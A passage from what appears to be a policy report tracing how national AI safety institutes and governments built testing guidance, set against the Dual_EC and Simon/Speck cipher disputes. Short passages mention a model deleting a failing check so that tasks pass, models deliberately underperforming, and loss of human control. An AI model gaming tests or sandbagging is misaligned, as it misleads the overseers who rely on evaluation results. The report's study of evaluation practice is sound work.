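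The members expected the collaborative profiles to make results repeatable and comparable. Deeper examinations probably depend more on a laboratory's judgement, which a foreign government cannot easily check. The members also limited recognition to accepting that the other country followed the agreed method, so a state can recognise a certificate and still refuse to use the product. In terms of the five layers, the members share a procedure but set their own thresholds for action.

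The CCRA also has a category for states that accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus joined as a "certificate consuming" participant in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. If the Network used a similar label, outsiders could see which members run tests and which rely on other members' results.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

The voluntary NIST Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes an organisation should aim for, such as detecting an intrusion. It had nine official translations by 2023, according to Nextgov's *Global Appeal of NIST Cyber Framework Leads to Multiple Translations, Possible Updates* (2023). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Six Functions Intertwined* names Italy, Poland, Israel, Japan, Uruguay, Niger and Australia among the countries that adopted or adapted the first version.

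A NIST official told Nextgov that people abroad had found the framework useful and had offered translations. The United States has also promoted it, for example through NIST presentations at government dialogues with Japan, the Philippines and Poland.

Several governments adapted the framework to their own needs. Israel's cyber directorate based its own method on it and added material for Israeli organisations. In NIST's *Israeli National Cyber Directorate Success Story* (2020), the directorate explained that older methods had concentrated on identifying risks, protecting systems and recovering from attacks, and that the framework strengthened detection and response. It also wanted a common international language for cyber defence. These reasons suggest both learning and coordination around a focal point, but the source is selective, since NIST is unlikely to publish a success story about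 a country that tried the framework and dropped it.

Italy's first national framework took much of its content from NIST's. The 2025 version also draws on NIST's latest edition but adds privacy controls and helps organisations comply with EU law, according to IAPP's *Italy updates national cybersecurity and data protection framework*. Uruguay made the voluntary NIST framework compulsory for its government agencies and was preparing a version for the financial sector, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *The NIST framework abroad*.

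Israel and Japan adopted the American cybersecurity framework but opposed the American ciphers Simon and Speck, so neither deference to the United States nor distrust of it explains their choices. The framework carried much less risk. Anyone can read it in full, use some parts and rewrite others. With a cipher, both parties to a conversation must use the same version, and even experts may miss a hidden flaw.

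### Which checks worked

The Norwegian and Dutch critics of Dual_EC had the expertise but no vote. Their papers appeared after ISO had published its standard, and NIST could ignore them. The German, Japanese and Israeli critics of Simon and Speck sat on the ISO committee, so the Americans had to persuade or outvote them.

The openness of the design process also affected support for the standards. The American drafts of Dual_EC were mostly closed to the public, and none of the published documents named the NSA as the algorithm's author. From 2013, any academic could try to break Simon and Speck, but the designers lost support because they withheld their reasoning.

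A formal vote helped only when its result was binding and enough voters understood the proposal. In 2003, 19 countries approved a draft without Dual_EC, but the American version still replaced it. In the first ballot on Simon and Speck, more countries abstained than voted. Many national standards bodies lack the experts to judge every proposal, so a few countries with strong cryptographers did most of the checking.

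Two cases are not enough to show which of these checks mattered most. Simon and Speck faced expert delegates, public analysis and a two-thirds rule all at once, and the committee considered them after Snowden's leaks. Without the leaks, it might have approved them as it had approved Dual_EC. NIST's advisers concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but, in Kelsey's summary, must be able to "assess and reject it when warranted". An AI institute that borrows an American test likewise needs to be able to assess the test and reject it if necessary.

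### Where AI testing differs

ISO took more than three years to reject Simon and Speck, and the ciphers' basic designs did not change in that time. An AI benchmark can be saturated within months, so a review that slow might approve a test that is already out of date.

Secrecy is harder to avoid in AI evaluation than in cryptography. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows its design, because only the key has to be secret. But published benchmark tasks can leak into training data, and some tasks about weapons are dangerous to publish. The institutes can publish their procedures and share the sensitive tasks privately, but then only the governments that receive the tasks can check them. Canada's part in Dual_EC suggests that an invited ally may not check them reliably.

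Cryptographers could use algebra to show that Dual_EC might have a back door, but AI evaluators have no comparable way to prove that a test misses a dangerous ability. A model may score low only because it was prompted badly, and another institute often has to run its own test to find out.

Shared standards are less necessary in AI testing than in encryption. Two computers must use the same cipher to communicate, but two AI institutes can test the same model in different ways and compare their results.

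## What the Network's guidance takes from American, British and other sources

The Network's members spent much of 2026 writing shared guidance on one kind of test. They built on a draft that CAISI had published on the same subject earlier that year. They named many of their sources, so readers can see which advice they credited to the Americans and which to others.

### From San Diego to Seoul

The work goes back to December 2025, when CAISI hosted the members in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They talked with researchers and companies about automated evaluation, in which a program or a judge model marks the answers.

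On 30 January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and AI agents with automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating advanced models with leading American AI organisations, as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. CAISI invited comments until 31 March but did not plan to publish them.

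Two weeks after the draft came out, the Network published a short statement of what its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists eight areas of consensus:

1. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start.
2. They should disclose enough for others to repeat the test.
3. They should match the test conditions to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its typical performance.
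4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
7. They should give error margins and make the tests realistic.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from one to another.

The members left open whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. They also left open what to test first when resources are short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

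Britain, the Network's coordinator, promised to lead the writing of more detailed guidance. The members finished it by their July meeting in Seoul. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, which test models built by others, while NIST also wrote for developers and business users.

As of late October 2026, NIST does not appear to have finalized 800-2, and the Network does not appear to have published more best-practice documents. NIST asked for comments on a separate evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon, between August and October. As with Dual_EC, allies have therefore relied on an American draft that NIST could still change.

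### What comes from the American draft

The Network's members describe their guidance as building on existing documents, "most notably" the American draft NIST AI 800-2. They name the draft in ten places, and in seven of those they refer readers to it for more detail, on subjects from choosing benchmarks to writing the code.

The two documents also have nearly the same layout:

| NIST's draft | The Network's guidance |
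|---|---|
| Defining objectives and selecting benchmarks | Defining objectives and selecting evaluations |
| Implementing and running evaluations | Implementing and running evaluations |
| Analysing and reporting results | No matching part |
| Glossary | Terminology |

Most testing guides would put objectives before procedure, so the order alone is weak evidence of borrowing. The matching headings are less likely to be a coincidence.

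The clearest borrowing is three principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity and cost control. NAAIMES describes them as "guided by" the American draft, and ExecutiveGov lists the same three in its report on 800-2.

Comparability means that a difference between two scores should come from the models, not from how evaluators tested them. The Network's members apply this strictly to marking but more loosely to prompts. Suppose model A scores 60 per cent with one prompt and 50 with another, while model B scores 40 and 65 with the same prompts. If evaluators use only the first prompt, A leads by 20 points. If they use the prompt that suits each model best, B leads by 5. The first method shows which model handles that prompt better, but the second is a better guide to what each model can do.

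External validity means results should hold outside the test. If a company wants a model to answer customers' questions, for example, the test should resemble real customer conversations. Cost control means balancing thoroughness against money and staff time, for instance when choosing how many questions to include.

Most statisticians would probably suggest the first two principles without reading anything from NIST. Cost control is a less obvious choice for a principle of equal rank, so two groups working separately would be unlikely to settle on exactly these three. Both the acknowledgement and the content suggest that the guidance drew on NIST's work.

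The members did not adopt everything in the American draft. dcod.ch's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that NIST recommends "canary strings", unique sequences of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. If a model can reproduce the string, the questions were probably in its training data. The Network's guidance instead recommends keeping the questions or answers private.

According to dcod.ch, the draft also describes budgets for agents, such as a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Such a limit stops one model from beating another just by using more computing power. The Network gives no figure, but refers readers to a British study in which models succeeded at cyber tasks more often with larger budgets. An institute that wants a fair comparison might therefore set a limit too low to show the most a model can do.

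These differences are weak evidence that the members disagreed with NIST, because the Network left canary strings and budgets for other documents. Canary strings mainly concern people who build benchmarks, and budgets mainly concern agents.

### British methods and British drafting

The members credit UK AISI for some of their most specific advice, the procedure for capability elicitation. They cite the institute's own protocol when they recommend splitting a benchmark into three parts and holding back 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final run.

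UK AISI published its approach to elicitation in 2025, before the American draft appeared. The percentages are not conclusive evidence of British origin, though. Machine learning researchers have long set aside about a fifth or a third of their data for a final test, and UK AISI may have adapted that practice.

The members also kept the British name for this procedure, "elicitation". They write that NIST calls it "performance optimisation", so they knew the American term and chose another. The two names suggest slightly different aims. "Optimisation" sounds like getting the highest score, but according to the Network's glossary, elicitation does not always mean looking for a model's upper limit. An evaluator may want to know how the model performs in ordinary use.

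NIST also writes about selecting "benchmarks", while the Network writes about selecting "evaluations". The Network warns in a footnote that other people use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. In January, CAISI had asked the public which terms the field should standardize. By July, CAISI belonged to the Network, whose guidance used different words from NIST's for two of the central ideas.

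The text shows signs that British officials wrote or at least edited much of it. Its opening and its explanation of why evaluators need clear objectives repeat UK AISI's February post almost word for word. The spelling is British, and each page carries the label "OFFICIAL", which British civil servants put on routine government documents, although Australia uses it too.

None of this shows who supplied each idea, but whoever edits a document for ten governments has some influence over it, because the others mostly respond to existing wording.

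### Singapore, Europe and the universities

The members refer three times to a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) on testing applications built with language models. They cite it on repeating trials, choosing a marking method, and fitting a test to a business's needs.

Their business example is software that helps an employer choose job applicants. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong, and the software shortlists 30 people, including 18 of the strong ones. Its recall, the share of strong applicants it finds, is 90 per cent (18 of 20). Its precision, the share of shortlisted applicants who are strong, is 60 per cent (18 of 30). An employer worried about missing good people might accept this result, but one with time for only a few interviews might not. The best test depends on the employer's needs, which a general ranking of models cannot reflect.

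The Network's guidance mentions the European Union's code of practice in a footnote. The code made external validity a requirement in July 2025, six months before NIST released the draft from which the Network took external validity as a principle. Psychologists have used the term since the 1950s, so the Americans, the Europeans and the Network could all have taken the idea from ordinary research methods, even if the Network took its list of three principles from NIST.

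The Network's guidance probably also draws on Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language model benchmarks that appears in the bibliography. The guidance usually calls the thing that a test measures a "construct", but in a short list of advice on whether a benchmark measures what it should, the word changes to "phenomenon" and then changes back. The drafters seem to have adapted this list from the paper's checklist without replacing all of its vocabulary.

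Researchers can also influence both documents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings from its authors' recent work on the reliability of AI agents to CAISI. The Network cites a paper that appears to report the same work. If NIST uses those findings in its final version, the two documents will share an idea that neither took from the other.

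### What the citations add up to

The bibliography of the Network's guidance lists 27 works. The table below groups them by the organisation that published them and shows how often the text and footnotes name or link to each organisation's works, excluding mentions of software.

| Publisher | Works in the bibliography | Mentions in the text |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISI | 3 | 11 |
| UK AISI | 3 | 5 |
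| UK AISI and CAISI together | 1 | 2 |
| Singapore's IMDA | 2 | 3 |
| European Commission | 1 | 1 |
| Universities, non-profits and others | 17 | 7 |

The guidance mentions American official work much more often than British, and ten of the eleven American mentions are of 800-2. The bibliography, however, suggests that the two countries' work mattered equally.

Which source leads depends on how the works are counted. Cozmin Ududec of UK AISI is an author of the joint paper and of six works in the last row. If those six count as British, UK AISI contributed to at least 10 of the 27 works, compared with 4 that NIST published alone or jointly. But the last row also includes two works from METR and one from RAND, both American non-profits, as well as papers by researchers at American universities. Counting these by the organisations' nationality would shift the result back towards the United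 States.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence. When the members refer readers to 800-2 for more detail, they may have taken their own advice from it, or they may have written the passage first and added the reference to avoid repeating NIST. The three design principles are better evidence because their content matches 800-2 as well.

### Which way the ideas travelled

NIST stated in February that the Network's preliminary consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", and gave the 800-2 draft as an example. Britain's account of the same consensus does not mention 800-2. NIST had a reason to emphasise its role, because it had promised to advance American interests through the Network. Its claim is also modest, because the consensus could include other members' ideas and could reflect CAISI's work without being derived from it.

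CAISI published its draft before the Network published its consensus, but the San Diego meeting came before both, so the order of events does not show who influenced whom. CAISI may have brought most of the draft to San Diego and persuaded the others, or it may have listened to them and revised the draft in the weeks before publication. Everyone at the meeting may also have agreed on the basics already, since METR had published a protocol for testing agents in 2024 and UK AISI had written about elicitation in 2025.

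The access dates in the Network's bibliography show only roughly when the drafters collected their sources. Many entries give 27 March 2026, which would mean the drafters were at work before CAISI's comment period closed. But one of these entries is for a Singaporean document dated 20 May, so the drafters must have updated the entry later without changing its access date.

The advice on logs is even harder to attribute to one country. A log is the full record of a test, including the prompts, the model's answers and anything the model did with its tools. The Network bases part of this advice on *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), a 20-author paper that it describes as joint work by UK AISI and CAISI.

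Logs matter because a score alone does not show how a model reached it. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 programming tasks, or 60 per cent. The evaluators then read the logs and find that in 3 of those tasks the model deleted the check that its program was failing. It solved only the other 9, or 45 per cent. Logs can also reveal the opposite error, when a model scores badly because it misread the instructions or refused to answer.

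The Network recommends that evaluators keep records from both the judge model and the model under test. It also recommends noting which company ran the model, because the same model can have different abilities at different providers, for example if one has compressed it to save money. When there are too many logs to read, evaluators can have a language model search them for cheating, as long as people check a sample of its findings.

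In 2025, CAISI published articles about cheating in agent tests and about reading transcripts. Hamin, who co-wrote the article on cheating, also worked on the joint paper. This makes an American contribution likely, but UK AISI's researchers had also written about automated marking and the statistics of evaluations before the joint paper. Because the two institutes wrote that paper together, a third institute that followed it would be following both.

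The final version of 800-2 could show more about who is influencing whom. If NIST adopts the term "capability elicitation" or the British way of splitting a benchmark, ideas will have travelled from Britain to the United States as well. If NIST instead drops one of its three principles, outsiders can see whether the Network does the same. Influence will be harder to trace because CAISI has decided not to publish the comments, so an ally may have suggested a change without outsiders knowing.

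### What the guidance leaves out

Languages and cultures were one of the eight areas of consensus in February. In the July guidance, they appear only in the opening sentence, which is about companies developing and using AI across borders and languages. An evaluator could follow every later step while testing a model only in English.

This omission complicates one argument for the allies' independence, which is that the interest in languages came from members such as Japan, Kenya and South Korea, which have obvious reasons to care about them. American evaluators have worked on languages too. NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks, compares 22 models on three benchmarks, including the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. The February consensus shows that the members agreed languages mattered, but not who proposed the idea or why the detailed advice left it out.

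The Network's later guidance omits two other points from the members' shorter February statement. The members had agreed that evaluators should report each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The guidance does recommend giving error margins and recording the settings, but it has no section on reporting like the third part of NIST's draft.

The biggest omission from the Network's guidance is agents. NIST's draft covers them, and The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) mentions the draft's advice on scaffolding, budgets and stopping conditions. Scaffolding is the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working through a task. A stopping condition determines when an attempt ends, for example after a certain number of steps.

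The Network recommends four works to readers who want to test agents, and 800-2, an American draft, is the only one published by a government. An institute seeking official guidance on agents could therefore rely on the draft more than an institute that tests only simple questions and answers. The members' next guidance, on agents, will show whether they adopt the American advice or replace it with their own.

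The Network also leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. It sets no thresholds either, so the members could have copied every line from NIST without adopting an American rule about which models are too dangerous to release.

### The members' own papers

Members also wrote separate papers on the questions they had left open in February. The AI Security Institute lists three of these papers, from Singapore, Canada and France. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* names a fourth contributor, the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, and none of the four is American or British.

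The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) traces its question to a discussion among the institutes' directors in San Diego. Singapore argues that testers should examine the whole application as well as the model inside it, because people use the finished application. An application may search a company's files, block certain answers or act through other software, and each of these functions can introduce a fault or prevent one.

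Singapore advises testers to identify the risks first, then build realistic test conditions and a set of questions that represents real use. They should measure both the result and how the application reached it. They can combine fixed rules, judge models and human markers to score the tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also discusses thresholds, which the Network's joint guidance leaves out. Its thresholds help to decide whether an application is good and safe enough for its purpose, not whether a government should delay the release of a powerful new model.

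Canada argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, except for details that could help someone cause harm, such as questions about chemical weapons or techniques that get past a model's safeguards. It also says evaluators should withhold some questions so that developers cannot train their models on them. The paper answers the open question about sharing in general terms, but two institutes could still disagree about which questions are dangerous.

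France's national institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with little time or money to begin with the decision the test will inform, asking who will make it and which results would change it. If an official would approve a model whatever its score, another test would be of little use for that decision. INESIA recommends that evaluators run quick tests first and go deeper only if these reveal something worth investigating.

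The papers are better evidence of independent thinking than the joint guidance, because each member answered under its own name. That independence is limited, though, because the members had drawn up the questions together at a meeting that CAISI hosted. The Network has not turned the answers into shared rules. Singapore can test applications by its own method, but other members have not committed to using it.

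## National testing guides and laws outside the United States

The Network's guidance is not binding, and its members also write rules and advice for their own companies. A government working alone can name the risks it cares about and choose which sources to cite, so its own documents are better evidence of its preferences than a text that ten governments had to accept.

Singapore and Japan have published voluntary testing guides, mainly for companies that build products on language models. Both recommend red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. South Korea and the European Union have passed laws that place duties on the developers of the largest models. Canada and Australia have voluntary codes that call for testing but give less detail about how to do it.

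| | Risks named | Tests | Sources | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Wrong answers, bias, undesirable content, data leaks, hostile prompts | Benchmarks and red teaming of the finished application | NIST, ISO/IEC, ASEAN | Voluntary |
| Japan | Ten areas for language models, including disinformation and fairness, and two for agents | Questions to check, software tools, red teaming | Japan's business guidelines, NIST, Singapore, an international scientific report | Voluntary |
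| South Korea | Safety risks of very large models, and harm from "high-impact" uses such as medicine | Risk assessment by the developer, with no set benchmarks | None in the statute | Binding since January 2026 |
| European Union | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Model evaluations, normally including outside evaluators | The AI Act | Binding law, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
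| Canada | Safety, fairness, security and misuse | Varied testing before release, including red teaming | A public consultation | Voluntary |
| Australia | Each organisation identifies its own | Testing before use and monitoring afterwards | ISO/IEC, NIST | Voluntary |

### Singapore

The Network cites a Singaporean guide, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), on repeating trials and marking answers. IMDA wrote the guide after a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real products. More than 60 companies commented on a draft. Testers first check the application's outputs without looking at how it works inside. If the results are poor, they examine its parts, such as the filters that block certain questions.

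IMDA recommends ten "core benchmarks". Five cover facts, law or undesirable content in Singapore and Southeast Asia, and IMDA was still developing all five in January 2026. The other five, four of which were already available, come from Meta, Microsoft, the security company Lakera and the US-based industry consortium MLCommons. The only core benchmarks that companies could use that month were therefore foreign, although IMDA suggested two existing Singaporean tests of undesirable content as a stopgap.

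These foreign benchmarks come from companies and a consortium, and American institutes can also use them, so they are not evidence that IMDA followed the American government. IMDA recommends MLCommons's safety benchmark only for content that is harmful or illegal in a "Western context", and it is building separate benchmarks for Singapore and its neighbours. An institute that copied without checking would have been unlikely to draw this distinction.

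IMDA recommends no public benchmark for bias, because what counts as fair depends on the use. It instead describes parity testing, which compares results across groups, and perturbation testing, which changes one detail and runs the case again. If changing only an applicant's name from Chinese to Malay makes a recruitment tool reject the applicant, the tool has a problem.

Singapore's IMDA leaves thresholds to each organisation, since a mistake matters more in a medical chatbot than in a poetry app, but it recommends a threshold of zero for some content, such as material promoting terrorism. One of its examples is Litmus, a testing service for government agencies with 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe responses. A chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers to the full set and still pass, but the agency would have to investigate and fix any that could seriously mislead citizens.

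American technology also enters through the software. *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, published by the AI Verify Foundation, which develops Singapore's Moonshot, explains how to run a test for data leaks. Its example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge model, so a Singaporean company that follows it will use an American model to grade answers on a Singaporean test.

### Japan

Japan's institute first published its main guide in September 2024 and has revised it twice. The latest version is Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), or Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety. It gives ten areas to evaluate in any system built on a language model:

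1. control of harmful output
2. prevention of false information and manipulation
3. fairness and inclusion
4. high-risk and unintended uses
5. privacy
6. security
7. explainability
8. robustness
9. data quality
10. verifiability

Japan AISI derived these areas from six principles in Japan's own guidelines for AI businesses, including human-centredness, safety and fairness. It also studied five foreign documents: two from NIST, two from Singapore, and the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, which it lists as British because Britain commissioned it. For its definition of AI safety, Japan AISI cites a British government page introducing UK AISI.

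The mix of sources is evidence that Japan AISI does not depend on any one country. It suggests that Japan was learning from other countries rather than yielding to pressure, since Singapore cannot press Japan to adopt its methods. Japan AISI also surveyed a range of software, including Britain's Inspect, Singapore's Moonshot and products from private companies.

In July 2026 Japan AISI added two areas for AI agents, one on how an agent behaves when it acts by itself and the other on how it interacts with its surroundings. To find them, it collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents. It sorted the risks by their impact and by the part of an agent system they affect, then turned them into questions for evaluators. One question is whether the agent can reach only the information and tools it needs. The Network had postponed covering agents until its next guidance, so Japan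 published its own advice first.

Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) relies more on American work. Its sources include NIST's draft on managing the misuse of powerful models and the published practices of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists Moonshot. As with NIST AI 800-2, an ally used an American draft before NIST finalized it. But Japan AISI then tested the method itself for the March 2025 revision by attacking a system that looks up documents before answering, and it published the steps and the resulting paperwork.

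Japan has also built its own evaluation software and released the code. Japan AISI (2026) explains that companies needed tools and datasets to carry out safety evaluations. The institute could have told them to use Inspect or Moonshot, which it had already reviewed, so its decision to build new software suggests that it wanted some capacity of its own.

None of this advice is compulsory. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that sets no penalties for developers, and the government adopted a basic plan under it that December. About six months later, it published a draft revision because AI had advanced so quickly. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the government was worried about cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and wanted to work more closely with foreign agencies and developers. The revision is an example of a common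 shock, since Japan changed its policy because of an American company's model, without any action by the American government.

### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Developers who choose another method must convince the Commission that it is adequate.

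The safety and security chapter of the code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their model might create.

Appendix 3 of that chapter is about evaluations. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, developers must demonstrate three qualities:

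- *Internal validity* means that a result is sound within the test itself. If a model passes a programming test because it found the answer key, the test lacks internal validity.
- *External validity*, also one of the Network's design principles, is missing if a model finds flaws in 20-line test programs but fails on real software with a million lines.
- *Reproducibility* means that others can repeat the evaluation and get the same result, which requires a record of the prompts, settings and tools.

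Appendix 3 also requires developers to try at least as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as a realistic attacker would, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Developers must normally let independent evaluators test the model too, unless, for example, it is similar to one already shown to be safe.

However, the EU largely lets developers set their own levels of risk, and each developer explains which levels it would accept. This resembles the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. European law turned an approach developed by companies, most of them American, into a legal duty.

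South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the Korean institute a basis in statute that the American and British institutes lack. Developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for instance in health care or lending, have further duties. The law does not specify which benchmarks to run. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

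Korea's government set the threshold for very large models at 10²⁶ operations, ten times Europe's. President Biden had used the same number in a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but Korea still chose 10²⁶ when it wrote its detailed rules later that year, so pressure from Washington is an unlikely explanation. Korea may have drawn on the old American rule or on a California law passed in September 2025 that used the same number. It may also simply have wanted a higher threshold than Europe's.

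### Canada, Australia, France and Kenya

Canada issued its voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, before the country had an institute. Signatories promise to test their systems in varied conditions and to look for weaknesses by attacking them. A bill that would have created legal duties lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The Canadian institute's paper on disclosure, written alongside the Network's guidance, is more specific about evaluations than the code.

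In September 2024, Australia published a voluntary safety standard with ten "guardrails", based on the ISO/IEC standard for managing AI and the NIST framework. It condensed its advice into six practices in October 2025, one of which is to test and monitor systems. Australia did not announce an AI safety institute until November 2025, so specialists in advanced models did not write either text.

France applies the EU's rules. Its institute, INESIA, brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory, and has written about what evaluators should test first. Kenya adopted a national AI strategy in 2025 but does not appear to have published a guide to testing models, so it has no national standard yet to classify as derived or independent.

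### What a crosswalk shows

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another. A company that has tested its chatbot for bias under Singapore's framework can save work by looking up which items in the American framework the same test helps to satisfy.

The American framework is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It sorts an organisation's work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework is a checklist based on 11 principles. Its Outcome 4.1 recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms. One item under NIST's "measure" function is to evaluate systems regularly for safety risks. A crosswalk between the two frameworks would match these items.

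Singapore's IMDA and the US agency NIST published a crosswalk, a table matching their AI frameworks, in October 2023. Singapore had launched its framework, AI Verify, in May 2022, eight months before NIST finished its own, so it could not have copied the final American text. But NIST had released a first draft in March 2022, and either agency could have read the other's work. Both could also have started from the OECD's 2019 AI principles. The crosswalk would look much the same in each case, because it records what the two finished texts have in common.

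A crosswalk is therefore evidence that two frameworks are compatible, but not that one was based on the other. The same caution applies to the Starter Kit, which IMDA describes as "aligned with" the NIST framework, an ISO/IEC standard and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The phrase means that users can combine these documents, but it doesn't show where IMDA got its advice.

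Japan and NIST produced a two-part crosswalk in 2024. The first part matches terms, and the second matches the content of the American framework to that of Japan's business guidelines. Japan AISI's evaluation guide also includes a simpler table, with a row for each of the ten areas, a column for each of the five foreign documents, and a dot wherever a document discusses the same subject. Most of the 50 cells have a dot.

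The table has so many dots that it is less useful as evidence of where the ten areas came from. If NIST and Singapore both discuss fairness, a dot under each doesn't show which of them influenced Japan, or whether Japan needed either as a source, since its own business guidelines already included fairness. Those guidelines may also draw on foreign work, so the Japanese origin of the ten areas does not prove that they are independent.

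Gaps in a crosswalk can be more informative than matches. Suppose a Japanese framework has no equivalent to an American item on suppliers. If Japan adds a similar item a year after publishing the crosswalk, the gap may have prompted the change. To check, a researcher would need two dated versions of the Japanese text, because a single crosswalk compares the frameworks at only one point in time.

### The revision of the NIST framework

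In July 2025 the American government announced a change to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) for domestic political reasons. According to the notice on the framework, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If allies still depended on the American lead, they would probably have dropped these subjects too.

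NIST has been slow to revise its AI risk management framework. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to officials preparing "targeted modifications", asking them to keep the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). Companies had invested heavily in using the framework, and it gave them a common language across countries. In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, NIST's notice still described the revision as "in progress", and version 1.0 remained the official text.

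Despite the delay, NIST has taken some steps in line with the Action Plan. It removed "safety" from the name of its AI safety consortium, a group of about 280 organisations. But one of the consortium's six task groups works on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST also published advice on handling incidents during AI training and presented it as progress on the plan. In April 2026, NIST announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it was planning a supplement for critical infrastructure.

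Singapore moved in the opposite direction to the American plan. Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its ‘starter kit’ for generative AI apps* (2025) reports that IMDA released a draft of its Starter Kit for comment in May 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the draft's four risks as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The final version, published six months after the Action Plan, added a fifth risk, bias in decision making.

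IMDA probably added bias testing for domestic reasons, not in reaction to Washington. It cites Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act, a 2025 law against discrimination in employment, which gave companies a reason to test hiring software for bias. AI Verify also already recommended bias tests. The addition is therefore good evidence that Singapore sets its own priorities, but not that it meant to oppose the American change.

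Japan also kept the disputed subjects of false information and fairness. The July 2026 guide still has a separate area for each, and Japan AISI added a question about agents to both. The new question under fairness is whether evaluators can observe an agent gradually accumulating information that favours certain groups or viewpoints. Japan AISI still lists the 2023 American framework among its sources.

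This evidence gives only moderate support for independence on misinformation and bias. Neither government removed these subjects from its guidance when the White House announced its plan. But NIST has not yet published a revised framework, and an institute that relies on the framework would reasonably wait for one. Both governments may also be keeping their existing guidance out of habit. There is almost no evidence either way on climate change, because neither government had made it a separate area for evaluation. Japan AISI mentions environmental harm only within its broad definition of safety.

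The experiment also works less well for the EU and South Korea, because the EU published its code 13 days before the Action Plan and South Korea had already passed its law. A legislature can't revise a statute as easily as an agency revises a guide, so the lack of change in either place since then is weak evidence about influence.

The revised framework will be a better test. If Japan AISI cites it in a later guide and merges or drops the area on false information, that would suggest Japan follows NIST after all. The American switch to "super intelligence" provides another test. In a November notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a draft about "SI" instead of "AI". The Singaporean and Japanese guides came out before that change. There is no scientific reason to adopt the new term, so an ally that adopted it would almost certainly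 be following the United States.

### China and India

China and India are neither members of the Network nor treaty allies of the United States. If they name the same severe risks as U.S. allies do, an alliance is not needed to explain the agreement.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself to foreign governments in 2025, links several existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety company, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework lists misuse for cyberattacks, misuse for biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. All four of the EU's named risks appear in some form, although the framework also covers accidents and wider harm to society.

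The laboratory defines two thresholds for each risk. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and controlled use. A "red line" marks a danger so great that the developer should suspend development or release. When the laboratory's researchers tested leading models that month, they found none past a red line. Most were past the yellow line for persuasion, and they could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. Developers have since replaced those models, but the method closely resembles the policies of American companies.

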